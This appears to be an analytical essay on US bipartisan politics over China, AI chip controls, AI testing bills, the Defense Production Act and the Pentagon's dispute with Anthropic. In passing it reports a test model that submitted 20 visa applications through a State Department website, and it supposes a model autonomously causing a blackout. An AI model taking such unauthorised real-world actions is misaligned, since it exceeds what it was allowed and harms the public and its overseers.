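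The opposition's treatment of the president is one sign of whether the parties are united or competing. A united opposition would support him or stay silent, but Gregory Meeks told a hearing in January 2026 that the Trump administration was "ceding our advantages in the AI race" and using export controls as a bargaining chip in tariff talks, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). He was trying to look tougher than Trump, much as Kennedy had tried to look tougher than the Republicans.

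Conviction is a better explanation than party competition for why so many Republicans also backed chip limits that their own president's officials resisted. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Why foreign policy is still bipartisan*, the political scientist William Bendix said that members of Congress sponsor foreign policy bills according to their ideology, even when the presidency changes hands, though their final votes are more partisan. He and Gyung-Ho Jeong also found that hawks usually win congressional votes against doves, whoever is president.

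Linggong Kong studied 138 congressional votes on China from 1989 to 2024 and found that the parties' differences shrank significantly on national security, where both became more hawkish, but remained large on trade and cultural exchange. These findings partly support Carothers and Sun, who argue in *Why Polarization Won't Stop Washington's New Bipartisan Consensus on China* that the consensus can survive. But they also fit the more skeptical view in The Diplomat's *The US Consensus on China Is Just a Mirage* (2021) that Republicans prefer military spending and Democrats prefer industrial policy.

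Counts of bills make the parties' agreement on China look stronger than it is. *All Bark and No Bite*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, found that 249 of 576 China bills introduced between January 2023 and July 2024 had sponsors from both parties, but one sponsor from the other party was enough for a bill to count. All the China bills that became law had support from both parties, but Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate, so a purely partisan bill had almost no chance of passing.

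The Diplomat's *Does the 2024 US Defense Policy Bill Signify Bipartisan Agreement on China* (2023) argues that ordinary members of Congress are more likely than its leaders to disagree over China. That would help explain why chip limits can get into a defense bill that a few senior negotiators write, while a separate bill on chips might draw more objections.

The agreement also tends to stop where a policy becomes politically risky. In June 2021 the Senate voted 68 to 32 for a large technology and manufacturing bill to compete with China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) complained that both parties liked promising factory jobs but avoided steps, such as trade deals, that might upset voters or powerful interest groups. A narrower version of the bill became the CHIPS Act in 2022, with votes from 17 Republican senators and 24 House Republicans. The act is the best recent example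 of the rivalry producing a domestic policy, though its main attraction was money for American factories. Mandatory AI testing offers no comparable benefit to a member's district.

### What officials and congressional aides think

Foreign policy professionals have not always been more united than the public. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Divisions on US-China Policy* reports that in 2020 Republican and Democratic professionals differed significantly on the seriousness of the threat from China and how to respond. On Taiwan, however, professionals supported a US defense of the island, while the public opposed it. Both parties in Congress have since become more hawkish, so the survey is too old to show what professionals think now.

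Local officials are the group whose views on AI are best studied. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. This narrowed the party gap from 32 points to 16, a larger change than chance would normally produce.

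Local officials in the two parties had similar expectations about the effects of AI. Across both surveys, 56 percent of officials thought it would make a war between great powers more likely. They differed more on policy. Democrats were more supportive even of subsidies for American chipmaking, which Republicans might have favored as a way to compete with China. These officials don't write export rules, and most did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

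Congressional aides also seem closer together than the members they work for. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 96 percent of Democratic aides and 77 percent of Republican aides in a survey by CNCT's Capitol Pulse said government should regulate AI. The other 23 percent of Republican aides said private industry should. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that about 57 percent of aides in each party wanted a mix of federal and state rules in another survey, which the Institute for Family Studies (2026) reported in February, even as Trump was trying to override state laws. It is unclear how many aides answered, so small differences mean little.

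Few experiments have tested whether party cues change people's views on AI rules. The closest is Verasight's poll on public ownership, in which naming Bernie Sanders made little difference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, found that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. That result combines countries as different as Brazil and China, so it can't show that ideology is unimportant in the United States, where polls usually find a clear party gap.

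### Where the agreement stops

When members of Congress talk about a consensus on AI and China, they may mean that China is a threat, that AI makes the threat more serious, or that Congress should respond in a particular way. Each claim has less support than the one before it.

Few members of Congress openly dispute that China is a threat. Sanders comes closest, as he warned in a 2021 article against starting a new cold war. Members have also broadly agreed for years that AI matters to the rivalry. Ted Cruz said in 2016 that ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia could have "grave implications for national security." Ten years later, Meeks saw "an overwhelming consensus that America must lead the AI race."

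Members differ more on how much the race matters compared with AI's effects at home. Republican Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma complained that some Democrats cared more about utility bills and climate change than about winning. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, emphasized chatbots that say dangerous things to children and the cost of data centers, according to NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*. Members can have these domestic concerns without thinking China is harmless.

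The widest differences are over what to do.

| Politician | On the rivalry | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Brett Guthrie (R-Ky.) | The US "is in an AI arms race with China" | Faster permits for infrastructure |
| Andy Barr (R-Ky.) | The US is close to losing the race | More coal power for data centers |
| Brian Mast (R-Fla.) | Giving China any advantage is "nonsensical" | Limits on chip sales and checks on where chips go |
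| Gregory Meeks (D-N.Y.) | America must lead | Limits on sales of the most advanced chips |
| Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.) | "Win the race the right way" | Compulsory NSA review of new models |
| Josh Hawley (R-Mo.) | Cut nearly all AI ties with China | Energy Department testing, with state laws left in place |
| Ted Cruz (R-Texas) | Don't cede leadership to China | Limits on state AI laws |

Mast, a Republican, and Meeks, a Democrat, want similar chip controls. Hawley and Cruz are both Republicans who warn about China, but Hawley defends the state AI laws that Cruz tried to block. A politician's view of China therefore helps predict votes on chips much more than votes on rules for AI companies such as OpenAI.

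Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real, but that politicians also use talk of a race "to unlock" other policies, which need to be judged on their own merits. Barr's call for more coal is a good example, because someone could accept everything he says about China and still prefer gas or nuclear power. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried in January that colleagues kept repeating that they had to win the race but didn't say how.

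The parties have cooperated on rules for American companies mostly because of worries about AI itself. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, on subjects including journalism, election deepfakes and warnings from industry insiders. None was specifically about China. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal led the subcommittee that held the hearings and later wrote their testing bill together. Similarly, Solender reports that new bipartisan efforts followed public warnings from current and former AI company employees in September 2026. These efforts included a caucus on small AI businesses, led by South Carolina Republican Russell Fry and Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam.

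### How Trump's position moves Republicans

In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations that December. The group's leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, now each have a bipartisan bill on AI safety. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's choice of a "hands-off approach" then "really set things back in Congress."

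By June 2026, the parties in Congress appeared to hold quite different views on AI. NOTUS classified 256 members by their public statements and bills and found nearly 70 percent of Republicans generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of Democrats generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15 percent held the other party's majority view. NOTUS acknowledged that the categories were subjective. It moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed," mostly after their offices objected. The only Republican office to object wanted its member classified as more positive.

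Republicans generally prefer lighter regulation, so these figures don't prove that Trump changed anyone's mind. But Republican local officials moved toward regulation in 2023, when no Republican president was arguing against it. Some members of Congress also say they look to him. Vince Fong, a California Republican, said that "the president's leadership is critical" and called him the strongest voice on why America must lead in AI.

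Trump also uses China to argue against regulating AI at home. Solender reports that in the September post calling the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, Trump claimed Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. A Republican who supports testing American models must therefore defy the president and also answer the charge of helping China.

Republicans have been much more willing to break with Trump on chips. In a Republican primary, being tougher than Trump on China is less risky than being tougher than him on American companies. Trump also opposes selling China the best chips, so Republicans can present a ban as his own policy.

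Republicans' resistance to testing might weaken if Trump changed his mind, perhaps after the Super Intelligence Force delivers its report in February. Jay Clayton leads both that task force and the intelligence agencies, so Democrats could see its findings as expert advice or as Trump's politics. If people react to AI as they did to China in Myrick's experiment, Trump's support for a testing law would win over many Republicans without driving away many Democrats, though some Democrats would hesitate to let his appointees run the tests.

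## Whether agreement on China would lead to state control of AI

Agreement on China has not given Republicans and Democrats a common policy on American AI companies, but some people expect it to put the government in charge of frontier AI in the end. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for instance, predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Republicans and Democrats both see China as the country's main rival.
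2. Both think frontier AI will decide the rivalry.
3. Both conclude that they can't trust private companies to secure the technology or direct its use.
4. The government already has the legal powers to take control, or Congress can pass them.
5. Nobody with a veto stops it.

"Control" can mean anything from required testing to ownership, and the premises make testing look much more likely than ownership.

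### Why rivalry can also justify leaving companies alone

The votes on chips are good evidence that both parties see China as the main rival. It is less clear whether they think frontier AI will decide the contest. Many members of Congress say AI matters to it, but if Congress expected AI to settle the contest within a few years, it would probably have spent more time on AI.

People can believe that the US is in a race with China and that AI will be decisive without supporting state control. Trump's AI plan starts from both beliefs and concludes that the government should keep out of the companies' way. If a Chinese laboratory released a model better than any American one, one senator might decide that OpenAI needed fewer rules, while another might suspect that spies had stolen OpenAI's research and want federal guards at its data centers. Both senators would be more worried about China than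 before, but they would disagree more about policy.

The argument therefore depends mostly on distrust of the companies, and on more of it than is apparent, because both parties would have to trust the companies less than they trust whoever took over. A Democrat, for example, can think Anthropic is careless and still trust it more than Trump's Pentagon.

Politicians also distrust different companies for different reasons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objects that Anthropic refused some military work, and Elizabeth Warren objects that Nvidia tried to sell advanced chips to China. Aschenbrenner's worry was that AI laboratories can't keep out spies. Without owning anything, the government could deal with the refusal through compulsory contracts, the chip sales through export controls and the spies through security rules.

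### The atomic monopoly of 1946

The closest American precedent for a state monopoly is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. When the Second World War ended, the Army still ran the Manhattan Project, and the War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers help run its successor. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a civilian commission instead, and President Truman supported him.

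In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had exposed it. In March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had given Soviet agents information and samples of uranium. The spy cases gave supporters of military control a much stronger argument. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a military board with broad rights to review the commission's work. After protests from scientists and the public, he accepted a weaker board that would advise on military uses and could take its objections to the president through the secretaries of war and the navy.

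Vandenberg's compromise settled the dispute over civilian or military control well enough for the bill to pass. The Senate approved it by voice vote and the House by 265 to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1. The new commission would own the country's fissionable material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it. Companies could run those plants under contract but not own them. Congress also tightened secrecy and allowed the death penalty for passing atomic information to another country with intent to harm the United States.

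Much of this could happen again with AI. A spy case turned a general fear of the Soviet Union into demands for control of one technology, and a theft of OpenAI's model weights might turn fear of China into demands for control of AI. Both parties accepted federal control then and argued about which officials should have it. Trahan and Gottheimer now have a similar disagreement about whether the Commerce Department or the NSA should handle testing.

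When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the government already owned nearly everything the act covered. Congress was keeping companies out of an industry, whereas taking over frontier AI would mean buying out the shareholders of existing companies. No company was selling atomic energy to the public, so members hardly had to consider whether they trusted private developers. Atomic energy was also easier to control because uranium plants were huge and few, whereas a thief can carry off an AI model on a portable drive.

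Later events are evidence against the argument. Although Soviet tests of an atomic bomb in 1949 and a thermonuclear device in 1953 had made the rivalry more dangerous, Congress ended part of the monopoly in 1954 by letting companies own and operate reactors under federal licenses. Politicians had earlier cited the Soviet Union as a reason for the monopoly, but supporters of the change now warned that without it the country might fall behind the Soviet Union and Britain in nuclear power.

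After 1954, the government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons and still required reactor companies to hold licenses. No federal statute now imposes that much control on AI developers. A similar division for AI is easier to imagine than a complete takeover. The government would run its own military systems and license commercial models.

### What happened to the TikTok law

The 2024 TikTok law is an example of what can follow when both parties agree on China. Members of Congress feared that Beijing could make ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, hand over data on about 170 million American users or change what they saw. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to make ByteDance sell the app or lose access to American app stores, with 197 Republicans and 155 Democrats in favor. A revised version became law that April as part of a foreign aid package. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on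 January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline for a sale.

On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but later came to believe it had helped him with young voters. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Trump kept extending the delay for a year, until a joint venture led by American and Emirati investors took over the US business in January 2026. Congress did not stop him, and few people had standing to sue.

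A president can therefore delay even a law that passed with a veto-proof majority. If Congress told the Commerce Department to suspend dangerous models, Trump could tell the department to wait. Supporters of state control would need presidents willing to enforce the law for as long as it was in force, which for most AI bills would include at least one change of administration.

Congress's main concern about TikTok was its Chinese owner, which OpenAI does not have. The Supreme Court relied on that ownership when it rejected TikTok's free-speech claim, so an American developer would have a stronger defense. Congress also wanted TikTok sold to another private owner, not to the government. So although the law is good evidence that both parties will force out a Chinese company, it is almost no evidence that they would take over an American one. TikTok is more comparable to ChatGPT in its popularity.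 Half the country used TikTok, which gave Trump a reason to spare it, and a president might be just as reluctant to shut down ChatGPT.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

A president who wanted more control could start with powers he already has. The strongest are in Title I of the Defense Production Act, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's, and officials use this power routinely. If the Pentagon placed such an order with OpenAI, the company would have to run the Pentagon's requests before those of its other customers, but on the same model those customers use.

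Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and control how goods and services are distributed. The government used Title I to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts have barely tested these broader powers.

Other parts of the Defense Production Act are milder. Title VII lets the government demand information, and Biden's officials used it to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Republicans called that overreach. Under Title III, the government pays companies to expand production. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for its work under the act in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

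None of these powers lets the government own a company. The original 1950 act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. It is unclear whether the government can use Title I to make a company supply something it doesn't already sell. Some agencies have said it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. A Commerce Department rule also generally lets companies refuse such orders.

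Trump has used the Defense Production Act for purposes other than weapons production. In October 2026 he said he would spend $150 million under the act to increase gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas and diesel production*. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that month that the administration was steering the act's funds to Republican-backed energy projects, including a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Democrats who think Trump uses the act to reward allies will hesitate to extend it to AI.

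The Washington Post reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth and his deputy also discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage to bring Jensen Huang back as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act to bring Jensen Huang back to Nvidia?* The act doesn't let the government choose a company's chief executive, but one official said the government could have made Nvidia shift production to military work. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place, and nobody has shown that Nvidia received a threat.

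Most of the Defense Production Act also expires regularly. Congress let those provisions lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived them that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reports that the latest stopgap funding law extends them only to December 11, 2026.

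In April 2026, Republicans and Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a five-year extension that would narrow Title I, the government's broadest power over industry. The bill would limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit is weaker than it sounds because the president declares national emergencies himself, and no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

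### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest attempt to direct an AI company began in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

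On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until Friday to agree. Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act and to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because an order under the act would treat Claude as essential to national defense, while the risk label would treat it as a danger.

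Whether such an order would be lawful depends on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted Claude without the contract's limits, it could argue that the model was the same and only the terms had changed. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording slightly favors the government on that point. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product. Anthropic could also argue that an order to retrain violated its freedom of speech.

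By Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat, Lawfare reported, so no court had to rule on it. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Once the designation took effect, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

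#### Two courts, two answers

The government based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had broken one of the laws and punished Anthropic for its opinions. She found that officials had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

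On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Trump had nominated both judges in the majority. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, wrote that openly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covered.

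Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that, by the appeal, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still upheld the designation, finding it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could offer updates. Nearly every AI developer does both, so the ruling could give the Pentagon considerable leverage over developers that set conditions on how it uses their models.

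In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and courts tend to be cautious about overruling the Pentagon on what it buys.

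#### Who took which side

Democrats immediately criticized Hegseth's threat against Anthropic. Warren and Andy Kim said Congress had not passed the Defense Production Act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies." They warned that Hegseth would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the act and weaken the country against China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Both firmly support chip controls, and here they used the rivalry with China to argue against state control.

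Leon Panetta, who led the CIA and the Pentagon under Obama, joined other former security officials in backing Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthened the American lead in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reported that a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. The Trump administration had promised to free AI companies from government, but it was now defending its power to punish one. Democrats who wanted to regulate these companies defended Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

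The Pentagon also had an easier option than compulsion, which was to buy from other companies. By May 1, 2026, xAI, Google and six other technology companies had agreed to supply AI for its classified systems, Harris and Cho report. As long as several companies have similar models, the government can replace a company that refuses. A compulsory order would be much more tempting if one company pulled far ahead and then refused.

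### Control through export rules

The administration soon turned to a stronger tool, export controls. Harris and Cho report that on June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department put controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The department lifted them on June 30.

The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Under US export rules, giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the controls forced both models out of public access. It argues that the voluntary reviews have become "de facto licensing."

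The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate With Government* reported that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a member of the Super Intelligence Force, has since vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that don't cooperate. A company that saw what happened to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a good reason to volunteer for a review. Companies also had few public rules to rely on, because the administration had not published its review framework by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

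The Super Intelligence Force has since called reporting and fixing AI incidents a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which draws on Axios. The announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. As reported, it named no penalty for companies that don't report incidents.

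These measures are the best evidence that state control can grow under a president who says he opposes it, but weaker evidence that agreement on China is the cause. The June controls applied to foreigners, so China may have been part of the reason, but the administration gave little public explanation. Congress never voted on them. Libertarians dislike them as much as the Center for American Progress does, and the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that a future president could use the same powers against a company he considered "too woke."

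### How today's measures could grow

Security standards for model weights are probably the easiest next step. The fiscal 2026 NDAA told the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI that contractors supply. Congress could extend these standards to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it sells to the military. They might require isolated computers, background checks on staff and inspections by federal officials. Both parties could present them as a way to stop Chinese spies. Over time, officials might decide who could work at OpenAI and where it could build, even though its shareholders still owned it.

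Required access to models could grow in a similar way. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would need a test like the classified one in Trump's June order. Congress could turn Gottheimer and Lawler's bill into a licensing law just by deleting the exception for missed NSA deadlines.

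Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but the industry and other officials objected, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

Compulsory orders would be most likely in a military crisis. If China blockaded Taiwan, a president could declare a national emergency and order data centers to run the Pentagon's work first. The House committee's limits on Title I would still allow this. The president might then order an unwilling company to accept a military contract, which would reopen the question left unsettled in February. Taking ownership of the company would be a much larger step, because Congress would have to authorize it and pay the shareholders.

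These powers don't always grow. Biden's reporting requirement ended the day he left office, and Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models in less than three weeks. Powers that depend on one president's orders can be created and ended quickly, but a statute with a permanent office and staff is much harder to remove.

### What could hold it back

Distrust of the sitting president is the strongest obstacle to state control in 2027 and 2028. Democrats will control the committees, but Trump's appointees would use any power that Congress created. Republicans may have the same distrust if a Democrat wins the White House in 2028. This distrust will probably affect what kind of control Congress chooses more than whether it chooses any. Members who expect the other party to hold the power have a reason to insist on deadlines, written findings and appeals to a judge, as the FRONTIER Act's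 sponsors did.

Companies can slow state control, as Nvidia did when it helped get the GAIN AI Act removed in 2025. But large companies might accept a system that their smaller rivals couldn't afford. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favors light regulation, warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even voluntary reviews could favor established companies. Defense contractors accept heavy government oversight because the government is also their best customer, and OpenAI might accept it for the same reason.

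Courts would be a serious obstacle to a takeover by executive order. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that they would quickly block a licensing system with no basis in statute. Courts are a weaker check on narrower measures that have a statutory basis. Export law gives officials wide discretion, and the June controls ended before most lawsuits would have been decided. Anthropic won its California case in August, about five months after the designation, but by then the Pentagon had found other suppliers.

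Progress in the talks between Washington and Beijing would reduce the pressure to treat AI as a weapons race, but it would not necessarily reduce state control. To assure China that no American company was training a forbidden model, the US government would have to inspect the companies' data centers and be able to stop a training run. A serious agreement might therefore require more control over OpenAI than the race has produced so far.

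### Events that would test the argument

The argument is harder to dismiss than it looks because one event could make all its premises more likely. If the FBI proved that China had stolen a frontier model's weights, both parties would trust the model's developer less, Congress would find it easier to pass a law and the president would find it harder to veto one. If distrust of the companies, a usable law and the absence of a veto each had an even chance, the chance of all three would therefore be higher than the one in eight expected if they were independent.

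| Event | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal of the Defense Production Act, due by December 11, 2026 | Congress keeps Title I broad and gives AI as a reason | Congress adopts the House committee's limits |
| The Super Intelligence Force's report, expected around February 1, 2027 | It recommends compulsory reviews, and leaders of both parties agree | It recommends keeping reviews voluntary |
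| The appeals court's decision on rehearing Anthropic's case | The designation stands, and Democrats stop objecting | The full court overturns it, or Congress restricts such designations |
| Another federal order against an American model | Both parties' leaders defend it as necessary against China | Democratic committee chairs investigate it as an abuse |
| A floor vote on a testing bill | Large majorities in both parties vote yes and cite China | The bill gets no vote, or the parties split over it |
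| A proven Chinese theft of model weights | Congress puts every frontier developer under federal security rules | Congress offers only advice and grants |

The reasons for each decision matter as much as the result. If Congress passed a licensing law after an American model autonomously caused a blackout, state control would have grown for a reason other than rivalry with China. Committee reports and floor speeches would show whether members were thinking mainly of China or of the model. The theft of a model's weights would be the best test, because it would give both parties the same reason to distrust a company, and they would have to decide whether they distrusted the government more.

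Aschenbrenner's version of the argument also gives a date, so his prediction will have failed if the government has not started its own project by the end of 2028. People who expect state control without saying when can always say it is still coming.
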